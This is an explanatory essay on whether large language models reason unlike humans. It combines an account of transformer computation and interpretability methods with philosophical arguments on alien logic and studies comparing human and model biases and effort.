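# Whether large language models reason unlike people, and how to interpret the representations they learn

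## What is being asked, and how a language model computes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time, by arithmetic on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, rather than developers, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the program continues text well. These programs now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems in ordinary human language. Researchers disagree about whether they use something like human reasoning to do this, although their fluency makes it easy to assume that they do.

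Most developers who release their model's weights keep back the training text and parts of the recipe, but the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 16 billion weights that its developers released as fully open, including the training data. Suppose someone asks such a model for 17 × 24 and it correctly answers 408. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the model on the question and print every multiplication that led to the answer. Even with this complete record, a reader couldn't tell whether the network had stored the product from a times table in its training text, added 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, or used a method that isn't in any schoolbook.

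### From text to the next token

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design introduced in 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or parts of words that need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of typically thousands of numbers that were fixed during training.

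That vector passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so that x becomes x + f(x), where x is the vector and f is whatever that layer computes. Researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream. Because every layer reads from this sum and adds to it rather than overwriting it, the thirtieth layer can still use a result from the third.

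Layers do two kinds of work. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of what those positions hold. Keller and Eisenmann's illustration is the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both sports and animals, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Feed-forward blocks then work on each position separately. They consist of neurons, and in the simplest design a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, stays at zero unless the sum is high enough, and otherwise adds a fixed pattern of its own to the stream in proportion. (In a "mixture-of-experts" model such as Instella each token passes through only some of these blocks, so that 2.8 billion of the 16 billion weights take part at any one token.)

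The numbers that a network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

After the final layer, the model computes a score z(i) for each token i in its vocabulary from the last position's vector, and converts the scores into probabilities with p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). The program picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

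This loop limits how much a model can do in sequence. Within one pass, computation runs only upward, through a fixed number of layers. The chosen token is what carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where further steps can build on it. A model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer can therefore carry out longer sequences of dependent steps than one that answers at once. Researchers call such text a chain of thought, and they call steps that take place in the activations, without appearing as text, latent reasoning. (Some newer designs run the same layers several times before writing a token, which leaves more room for the latent kind.)

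### How training shapes the weights

Training begins from random weights. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in a passage of text. The loss at each point is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Instella's developers ran this procedure over 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and computer code.

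Nobody specifies what a vector should stand for. Training tends to adjust the weights so that the model keeps track of information that lowers the loss, such as whether a sentence is a question or which character in a story holds the key. The model represents this information in whatever arrangement of numbers training happens to find. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

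Language models are trained to predict human writing, so one would expect them to pick up many human distinctions. But predicting text is a different task from writing it. A writer has something to convey, while the training procedure rewards only a good distribution over next tokens, which people are poor at producing. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, outperforms people at this task.

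Developers then train the pretrained model further on examples of instructions followed well and on human ratings of its responses. They also train models meant for hard problems by reinforcement learning on outcomes, sometimes with almost no human guidance on the steps. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a pretrained model with a trillion weights and gave it no worked solutions to copy. The model generated sixteen responses to each mathematics problem. A response earned one point for a correct final answer and one for the required layout, with reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. The training procedure compared the sixteen responses with each other and made the tokens of the better ones more probable. The model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, after the first stage of this training and 92.5% after a later stage.

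That reward does not depend on whether each step follows from the one before it. When a response ends correctly, training reinforces its useless or mistaken steps as much as the steps that led to the answer. Tang and colleagues found that the plain version of the method tended to produce long, repetitive and badly structured text, and they added stages to shorten it. They also report that habits such as checking one's own work appeared without anyone asking for them. It is hard to tell how far this training created those habits, because the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people check their work. Tang and colleagues describe the early part of training as unlocking "dormant pathways".

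### Tools for reading activations

Here, a representation is an internal state that reliably tracks something and that later computation uses. Researchers need different tools to show that a state tracks something and that later computation uses it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the method's open problems, since a probe detects correlations rather than causes. An intervention tests for causes. The researcher removes an internal state, swaps it for one from another input, or adds to it, and observes what changes downstream.

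Probing can only test for properties the researcher has already thought of. Looking at single neurons avoids this limit, but a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They propose that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are active at once. A feature here is a direction in activation space, involving many neurons, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

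To recover such features they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present for this input, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for large or numerous f values, so most of them are zero for any one input. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 features, many of which were far easier to describe than the neurons. They left open whether a network is composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description imposed afterwards.

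A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. For 17 × 24, a circuit might include the components that pick out the last digits, 7 and 4, and those that use them to produce the final 8. Finding a circuit comes closest to answering the question that the printout left unanswered.

### Three levels of description

An older form of that question comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that a full account of any system that processes information has to describe it at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

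One of Marr's own examples was the cash register. It computes addition, as one can tell from the rules its totals obey, such as that the order of the items makes no difference. Suppose a register and a shopper both add $2.99, $4.99 and $1.50. The register adds digit by digit and carries. The shopper rounds the first two prices up, gets $9.50, and subtracts two cents. Both get $9.48, so they agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. (A register with gears and one with a chip might differ only at the implementation level.) Correct totals would never reveal the difference, but mistakes might. A shopper who forgets the last step is off by two cents, whereas a faulty carry throws the total off by ten cents or a dollar. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend studying language models with this sort of evidence,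 including patterns of error, because psychologists have long relied on it to study minds they could not observe directly.

Knowing how a language model was built does not settle all three of Marr's levels. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the chips, the software specifies every matrix multiplication, and the developers wrote the training objective. But the software specifies the same matrix multiplications for a transformer with random weights, which cannot multiply numbers, as for one that answers 408. The two differ in their weights, and Marr's algorithmic level concerns the method those weights embody. Some earlier writers had placed the training procedure at that level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) instead places the trained network's representations and algorithms there, because researchers now have the means to study them directly.

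The computational level is also somewhat unsettled, because it can be ambiguous which problem a model is solving. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. Although GPT-4 was asked to count, its errors reflected its training to predict text. Later models have had far more training on correct outcomes, so these figures are weak evidence about them, but the ambiguity remains.

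### Three questions in one claim

The word "alien" covers several claims in Jakub Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that AI is "grown more than designed", that the resulting intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that because it comes from a fundamentally different process, we cannot assume that it follows human principles or generalises from them as a person would. The different process is training, which does not show that the finished system reasons differently. Pachocki does not quite claim that it does. He concludes that we cannot take the similarity for granted, which is a fair inference but a weaker claim than the title suggests.

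Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Can't Let Silicon Valley's Case for Braking AI Frighten Us", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business and technology site, objects to the metaphor that AI models are "grown". It argues that people choose the loss function, the data and the optimiser, and that the metaphor shifts responsibility away from them. It also argues that the metaphor presents a gap in present knowledge as something unknowable in principle. The point about responsibility is sound, but it concerns how training is set up and doesn't address the representations that models learn. The second objection does not apply to Pachocki, who compares the study of these systems to neuroscience and says that it finds small mechanisms, though not yet a description of the whole that anyone can fully understand.

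Sébastien Bubeck, a colleague at OpenAI, has described the same kind of system in nearly opposite terms, saying in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He was answering a question about whether a celebrated proof had relied on outside proof-checking software, and he meant that the model had worked through the problem in its own written steps. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says in the same article that such steps need not describe any reasoning at all. He suspects that they mostly help the model retrieve something close to an answer from what it absorbed in training.

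Much of this disagreement comes from conflating things that can vary independently. One is *process*, or whether the steps between question and answer are ones a person would take. The shopper and the register differ in process, but not in any other way that matters to the customer.

Another is *concepts*, the distinctions that a system draws. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, and others that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. Both features are familiar to people, but no one would sort animals by them. Whether models also have concepts that people have no name for is a separate question.

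The remaining one is *standards*, the norms that determine whether reasoning is correct. Standards can hardly differ in arithmetic, since 408 is the right answer by any method. Elsewhere, the training reward sets the standard, and it may not quite match what people care about. When the problems in the Ring-Zero training grew too hard for simple answer-matching, Tang and colleagues had another language model compare each response with a reference answer and decide whether it was correct. From then on, training reinforced the responses that this model judged correct, and those responses are correct only as far as its judgments are reliable.

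## The conceptual argument: non-human reasoning need not be irrational

How a system reaches a conclusion is a factual question that an experiment might settle. Judging whether the conclusion follows from the information the system had requires a norm, which a description of the steps doesn't supply. Logic and probability theory contain such norms. For example, a valid argument is one that cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, and this definition doesn't mention people.

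Logicians have long used methods of reasoning that differ from how people think. Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who founded modern logic, built his system of 1879 on a single rule of inference, which concludes A from "if B, then A" and B. Earlier logicians had listed many more rules. Frege chose the restriction for convenience, and writes in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952) that it is "in no way meant to express a psychological proposition". In a later work he warns that his proofs will seem roundabout to readers who believe they can grasp the result in one act of understanding. Hardly anyone thinks in steps like Frege's, but they make proofs easier to check because they expose every assumption.

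### Four cases

A process can therefore be human or rational without being both. In the table, a process counts as rational if it responds to what supports the conclusion.

| | Rational | Irrational |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Column addition. For 47 + 38, add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, then add 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8. The answer is 85. | Accepting a bad argument for a believable conclusion. "All trees have roots. Oaks have roots. So oaks are trees." |
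| **Non-human** | Adding by rotating angles. On a dial with 100 marks, turn the pointer 169.2° for 47 and then 136.8° for 38. It stops at 306°, which is mark 85. | An answer that flips with an irrelevant detail. A system asked about 47 stamps and 38 more answers 85 if the collector is called Ana and 75 if he is called Boris. |

The argument about oaks has true premises and a true conclusion. If "dandelions" replaces "oaks", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false, so the premises never supported the conclusion. People who accept the original argument usually rely on what they already know about oaks. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they have looked for it in language models too.

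Adding with the dial is a sound method with a known limit. Each mark is 3.6° from the next, so adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum, give or take a full turn. (Small neural networks trained on this kind of circular arithmetic have learned something similar.) The method gives the wrong answer when the pointer completes a full turn. For 67 + 58, it passes zero and stops at 25 instead of 125, whereas a person adding in columns who forgets to carry gets 115. Both methods are reliable within their limits, and we can tell them apart by the mistakes they produce.

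The stamp collector's name has no bearing on the sum, so a system that responds to it is not responding to what supports the answer, even when it answers 85. People are also swayed by irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Whether such a failure is non-human depends on which detail causes it.

"Irrational" is a harsh word for some of this reasoning. A process that ignores what supports its conclusion is non-rational, but people tend to reserve "irrational" for a thinker who should have known better. We can classify a language model's process as rational or non-rational without deciding whether the model is that sort of thinker.

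### What rationality requires

The table assumes one account of rationality, and philosophers have several. They would sort some language models differently.

On one account, beliefs are rational if they are coherent, meaning that they fit together. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Coherence is easy to test in a language model, because we can ask it for the probabilities of a statement and its negation and check whether they add up to one. How the model computes them doesn't matter. But a model could pass this test and still be wrong about nearly everything, like a conspiracy theorist whose beliefs are consistent but false. It is also unclear which of a model's outputs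 are its beliefs, since the same model will argue that the earth is flat if prompted to.

The table relies on an account of rationality as responsiveness to reasons. A rational thinker reaches a conclusion because of the considerations that support it, and would give it up if they no longer held. We can test a model for this by changing one detail of a problem at a time. Changing 38 to 39 should raise the answer by one, while changing Ana to Boris should leave it the same. The process matters on this account, since two systems could give the same answers for different reasons, but it need not resemble a human's. The hard part is saying when an internal state serves as a system's reason for what it does next, rather than merely causing it.

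Philosophers who favour reliability judge a process only by how often it leads to true conclusions. For a model, that means measuring its accuracy, but it is hard to decide which cases to measure it on. GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters depended on how many there were, so no single figure captures how reliably it counts.

On the last account, associated with the economist Herbert Simon, a thinker is rational to the extent that it uses its limited time, memory and attention well. A shopper who rounds $2.99 up to $3 is sensible because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. A transformer has few sequential steps, but it does millions of multiplications at once within each layer and can look back at thousands of words without memorising them. Good use of those resources should therefore look different from good use of ours. Of the four accounts, this one gives the most direct grounds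 for expecting a rational system to use non-human methods. It is also the easiest to abuse, because one can excuse almost any mistake by naming a resource it might have saved.

### A table that is always right

Suppose a system adds any two whole numbers below 1,000 by looking up the answer in a stored table of a million correct sums. The system is coherent and perfectly reliable within that range, but is it reasoning?

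In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations this way, from a stored list of every sensible exchange up to a certain length. He concluded that any intelligence it displayed belonged to the people who had made the list. Much the same is true of the table of sums. Whoever filled it in did the calculations that support its entries, and the system stores only the results. If the entry for 47 + 38 were misprinted as 95, the system would print 95 but still give 86 for 47 + 39 and 84 for 46 + 38, because the entries are independent of one another. In a system that carries, a wrong rule for 7 + 8 would spoil every sum in which a 7 stands above an 8.

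So a system can be reliable without reasoning, although a person who trusts the table may be reasonable. But looking things up doesn't rule out reasoning. People who add in columns also remember 7 + 8 instead of working it out. They combine a small memorised table of a hundred one-digit sums with a procedure that extends it to numbers of any length.

A language model's size also limits how much it can store. There are about 10²⁰ ways to pick two ten-digit numbers, and a model with 16 billion weights cannot store a separate answer for each. If it reliably adds numbers picked at random from that range, it must be computing the sums, perhaps from smaller stored pieces. This argument doesn't apply to a famous puzzle, because the model could have memorized the solution from the web.

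Subbarao Kambhampati thinks models find their answers by "approximate retrieval", which he places, in Quanta Magazine, somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, interviewed for the same article, points to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. No one knows what statistical associations it relies on, but biologists use it because it works. Mitchell also wants "the right answer for the right reason", however, so that people can trust a system when they cannot check it. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever that ability is called.

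Linzen's standard seems good enough for answers that someone can check. When no one can check an answer, we have to consider the process that produced it, because past successes are a guide to new cases only if whatever produced the successes will keep working there. The table of sums, for example, has no entry for 1,000 + 1.

### Frege's beings with other laws of thought

So far we have assumed that the same norms apply to every reasoner. Perhaps a different logic would apply to a mind sufficiently unlike ours.

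In the foreword to the first volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893; English edition 2013), Frege imagined finding beings whose laws of thought flatly contradict ours and who get contrary results even in practice. He was attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how human minds work. Broadview Press' *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (2011) gives "if A and B, then A" and "2 + 1 = 3" as examples of laws these beings might reject, and suggests first asking whether anyone can really imagine such beings.

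The beings pose no problem for a believer in psychologism, who can say that their laws differ from ours. Frege's verdict, which James Conant quotes in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991), is that they would show "a hitherto unknown type of madness". This verdict rests on a distinction between laws of truth and laws of what people take to be true. "Every object is identical with itself" mentions neither people nor dates, so psychologism changes its meaning by replacing it with a claim about what people in 1893 were unable to believe.

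Frege then asks whether we or these beings are right. His opponents cannot address the question without admitting a standard independent of how anyone happens to think. They also have difficulty recommending their own theory, psychologism, to others. If calling something "true" means only that we cannot help accepting it, psychologism is at best true for us, and the beings may be free to reject it even as an account of themselves.

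An opponent could decline to discuss who is right and only record which statements each side accepts. Conant reconstructs Frege's answer as a dilemma. If the beings' judgments conflict with ours, they deny something we assert, and denial is already a logical relation. If the judgments merely differ, the beings disagree with us no more than one cow's moo disagrees with another's, and nothing shows that they are thinking at all.

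This is a good argument against replacing logic wholesale, but a much weaker defence of each particular law. Intuitionist mathematicians do not accept, as a general principle, that every statement is either true or false, yet other mathematicians follow their proofs without difficulty. The two groups share most other rules and can say exactly where they disagree. A machine that reasoned by intuitionist rules would be reasoning as some mathematicians already do.

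Conant finds in Descartes the thought that an utterly alien logic could exist without our being able to grasp it. Descartes held that God could have made contradictions true, although human minds cannot comprehend how. He thought we could touch such a possibility in thought, as we can touch a mountain without getting our arms around it. Conant denies that there is any such possibility to touch. Following Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, he argues that we have not yet given the phrase "illogical thought" a sense, though we easily assume it has one because we understand each word. The sentence "illogical thought is impossible" contains the same empty phrase, so on his view it isn't a discovery about minds either. The philosopher Peter Hacker, whom Conant criticises at length, reads Wittgenstein as using nonsense to point at truths that no one can state. The dispute continues, and La Vie des idées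 (2021) reviews a 1,069-page volume in which eight commentaries follow Conant's essay.

If Conant is right, people who say that a model may follow a logic where contradictions are true have not yet explained what to look for. That is a fair objection to their claim, but we cannot use it to learn what goes on inside the model.

### Wittgenstein's wood-sellers

Wittgenstein remarked that Frege never said what this madness would be like, but his own notes on the foundations of mathematics give an example. Some people stack timber in piles of any height and price it by the area of ground each pile covers. At $10 a square metre, a pile two metres high that covers three square metres costs $30. The same logs stacked one metre high cover six square metres and cost $60. A visitor might restack the logs in front of the sellers to show them their mistake, and they might answer that there is now more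 wood, so of course it costs more.

Barry Stroud wrote the best-known reading of this passage in 1965. As Štefan Riegelnik explains in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Stroud thinks Wittgenstein was trying to avoid both Frege's view that the sellers must be insane and the conventionalist view that they simply have another way of counting and calculating, which we might have adopted ourselves. Stroud argues that the sellers, who seem easy to understand at first, make less sense the further we apply our own categories to what they say and do. For them, a plank would have to contain more wood lying flat than on its edge, though it weighs the same either way. It is hard to see how such people could plan a house, or what they mean by "more".

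John Canfield disputed Stroud's reading in *Anthropological Science Fiction and Logical Necessity*, and there is room to resist it. Perhaps the sellers are charging for the use of the ground, or following some custom about land. Their logic would then be ordinary, but they would be keeping track of something other than the amount of wood, and the visitor would have mistranslated "more". Strange behaviour alone does not show whether someone is making a strange inference or an ordinary inference about something else. GPT-4's odd letter counts may likewise have been ordinary predictions of text.

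Scholars dispute how much choice Wittgenstein thought people had in such matters. Michael Dummett took him to hold that accepting a proof involves a decision. *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity* finds Stroud closer to the text than Dummett, but faults Stroud for leaving out the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* prefers a reading on which "three times three is nine" is a rule and not a description, but people did not pick it arbitrarily, because it is grounded in empirical regularities, such as three rows of three pebbles still making nine when someone counts them again. If that is right, there is some reason to expect a system that must operate in the same world, or predict people's records of it, to arrive at the same arithmetic, whatever method it uses.

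### Quine's linguist and the principle of charity

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who has to learn an unknown language using only what its speakers say and do. Suppose the linguist has translated a certain word as "and", then notices that people accept sentences joined by it when only one half is true. Quine's advice is to conclude that the word means "or", rather than that the speakers have an exotic logic. According to this principle, called the principle of charity, the more absurd the beliefs a translation attributes to speakers, the more likely it is that the translation is wrong.

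Quine nevertheless left room for very foreign ways of thinking. He wrote that in translating "we are bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own", which suggests that there was an alien pattern to adapt. His student Donald Davidson thought even that went too far. Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues that we cannot make sense of a conceptual scheme, or system of concepts, wholly different from ours.

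1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language, and people whose languages translate into each other can share one. A wholly different scheme would therefore belong to a language of which we could translate no significant part.
2. To recognise such a thing as a language, we would need some mark of a language other than our ability to translate it. Philosophers have proposed that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
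3. One can organise only what has parts. A person tidies a closet by moving the shoes and shirts in it, and would be baffled by an order to organise the closet and leave its contents alone. A language that sorts familiar things and events has enough in common with ours for translation to begin.
4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. The wholly different scheme thus turns out to be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
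5. We do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to yield, for every sentence, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side of that statement translates the German sentence.
6. "True but untranslatable" therefore gives us no way to pick out an alien scheme, and the idea of one has no clear content.

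Davidson considers an attempt to show, by small steps, that there could be a language we cannot translate. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and its speakers can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us they were, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

He then turns to languages that we can translate in part. His example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) The friend has either misjudged the boat or uses the word differently, and if his eyesight is good, the second is more likely. Whenever we interpret someone, we cannot work out what they mean without assuming something about what they believe, or the reverse, so we have to start by supposing that speakers are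 right about most things. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were *radically* different from our own.

### How far the argument reaches

Davidson's argument does not rule out differences in process. Adding by rotating angles is an unusual way to get 85, but a few lines of school geometry describe it completely.

It also allows for particular concepts that we lack. Davidson says that one language may have simple predicates with no match in another, and that we can make sense of such gaps when they are local because we have translated what surrounds them. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can learn where the boundary runs. He denies only that evidence could force us to call such a gap a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. A few features we have no names for, in a network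 where researchers can interpret many others, would be a local gap of this kind. Most of what people might discover about machine concepts would be partial failures of translation like this, which his argument does not rule out.

Davidson's stronger conclusion, against total failure of translation, is open to attack. Notes from Georgetown University, *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, suggest that he confuses having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with its actually speaking one. Thomas Nagel made a related objection in 1986. People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not translate a lecture on general relativity, but the lecture would still be true. We may stand in the same position towards some other mind. Davidson would reply that we can describe these people's limitation only because we understand both them and the lecture. That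 is true, but it only concerns what we can verify, and a claim can make sense even if we cannot verify it. Nagel's position therefore seems stronger. Davidson's argument then supports only a rule about evidence, that anyone who claims to have found a wholly alien reasoner should explain how they know that it reasons.

Davidson's argument is harder to apply to neural networks than to speakers, because his interpreter begins with sentences that somebody holds true. A vector of activations is not a sentence, and it isn't obvious that a network holds it true. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) builds on this difference, pointing out that researchers could locate an internal state, tell when it is present and measure what happens when they change it, without being able to put its meaning into words. The paper adds that most of what people call alien in AI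 requires no such state, since superhuman ability, unwelcome goals and ideas that no scientist would have thought of can all be described in human terms.

Their separation of finding a state from translating it is sound, and Davidson's argument does not rule it out, but it has a drawback. Suppose that a network adding 47 and 38 contains a state that usually appears when the sum ends in 5. A researcher replaces it with the state that usually appears when the sum ends in 7, and the network answers 87. The original state is then a good candidate for a reason. It is about something, it could be mistaken (by appearing when the sum ends in 6), and its effect on the answer fits what it is about. It can also conflict with other states, such as one that tracks whether the sum is even. Overheating the chip might also change the answer to 87, but heat is not about the sum, so it cannot be mistaken about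 it.

An untranslated state falls between these two. Experiments can show that it changes the answer, as the heat does, and it may also be a kind of reason that people never use. To show that it is a reason, researchers would need to understand it at least well enough to tell when the network had got it wrong.

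## Comparing people and models on the same tasks

Researchers can give people and language models the same problems and compare their answers, their mistakes and how much effort each problem takes, but a match is only limited evidence that they reason alike. Different methods can produce the same answer, as when a shopper and a cash register add up the same bill. A language model also learns from text that people wrote, so it may pick up human habits without sharing whatever causes them in people. Mismatches tend to be more informative, as long as both faced the same task.

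### Believable conclusions

The argument "every student reads, some readers write essays, so some students write essays" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, like the argument about oaks. In a village where three students and two journalists all read, but only the journalists write essays, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the form and the flaw, but people are much less likely to accept the new argument because they don't believe that any students are professors.

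In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems of this kind, which no model could have memorised, and gave them to people and to five language models of the time, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Even among arguments of the same type, the models tended to fail on the same ones as people did. On a much simpler task, completing sentences like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", belief did not reliably affect either group's accuracy.

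A third task separated people from models more clearly. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule says that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule one should turn over D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break it. People often choose D and 3, the two symbols that the rule mentions. The models made this mistake less often and were right more often, but they were more likely than people to turn over a card like F, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back. (These error patterns depended partly on how the researchers converted the models' probabilities into choices.)

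Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias that people and models share. The models may have copied bad inferences from text written by people. Or people and models may have learned separately that believable conclusions are usually true, which is a useful shortcut when most situations are ordinary. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing a model's training data to see whether the bias changes too.

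These models are now old, and the best newer models show little of the bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 arguments to 14 models and compared their accuracy when logic agreed with belief and when it didn't. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it ranged from 46.9 points in the most biased model to less than two in the strongest ones. They tested no people, and they counted conclusions about invented things such as "blargs" as unbelievable. Since nobody has beliefs about such things, the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of belief.

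Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a cleaner measure of the content effect. They averaged how much a believable conclusion raised a model's accuracy on valid arguments and how much it lowered accuracy on invalid ones. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B judged valid arguments correctly 100% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 60.9% when it wasn't. For invalid arguments, the figures were 67.5% and 98.0%. The content effect was therefore (39.1 + 30.5) / 2, or about 35 points. It fell to about 10 points when the model reasoned in writing before answering. In the newer Qwen3-14B, reasoning in writing reduced the effect from 21 points to 1.4.

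They also looked for the cause inside the models. To get a direction for validity, they averaged Qwen2.5's activations over the arguments it labeled valid and subtracted the average over those it labeled invalid. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using single statements the model labeled true or false. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. For validity and truth, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 across the main models and conditions, while for validity and harmlessness it was slightly below zero. Adding the truth direction to the activations made a model label invalid arguments valid, so the overlap contributes to the bias.

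Psychologists usually explain belief bias in people as the result of a fast, intuitive process that a slower one sometimes fails to correct. That explanation predicts less bias when people take their time, and models likewise show less bias when they write out their reasoning. But this is a similarity in behaviour, and the experiment is not evidence that people confuse validity and truth because they represent both along a shared direction.

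More reasoning does not reduce every bias either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched models that answer directly, on 30 problems designed to reveal cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased. On average, the models leaned away from the human error, except on anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. So a model can be biased on a test made for people without having the bias the test was designed to detect.

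### Similar scores by different routes

Accuracy alone is weak evidence of method, so Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game for *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that let them score two parts of the method separately. A player sees four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three are equally likely to show either colour. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased button. In some rounds the game blocks up to three of the buttons.

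Probability theory gives the chance that each button is the biased one after each press. At the start, each button has a 25% chance. If button A shows red, its chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. A second red raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 3 × 0.25), or about 52%. The best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased, then name the most likely button at the end. A player who follows this strategy wins 67.8% of games.

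The researchers collected 100 complete games from each of 46 people, and at least 1,400 from language models in each of 36 conditions. People won about 61% of their games, roughly the same share as the best models. To separate the effects of poor presses and poor final judgments, the researchers calculated how often a perfect judge would have named the right button from the evidence each player's presses produced. People lost only 1.5 percentage points through their presses and 5.8 through their judgments. Models that reasoned at length lost 5.1 points through their presses and 2.9 through their judgments. Subtracting both losses from 67.8%, the win rate without either loss, leaves about 60% in each case.

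So people gathered evidence better than these models but weighed it less well. The comparison is imperfect because people clicked on coloured buttons and could not select a blocked one, whereas models read a text version and sometimes chose blocked buttons. But people also followed more closely the best rule for choosing which button to press, particularly when a block had removed the most promising one.

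The researchers tested Centaur, a language model that its developers had trained further on human behaviour in psychology experiments. It performed near chance and no better than comparable models without that training. A model that resembles people in the experiments it was trained on may not resemble them in a new one.

### Time and tokens

Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues at MIT (2025) compared effort instead of accuracy. They gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed people's responses but counted the tokens of reasoning the models produced before answering, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer, and arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while the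 grids took the most of both.

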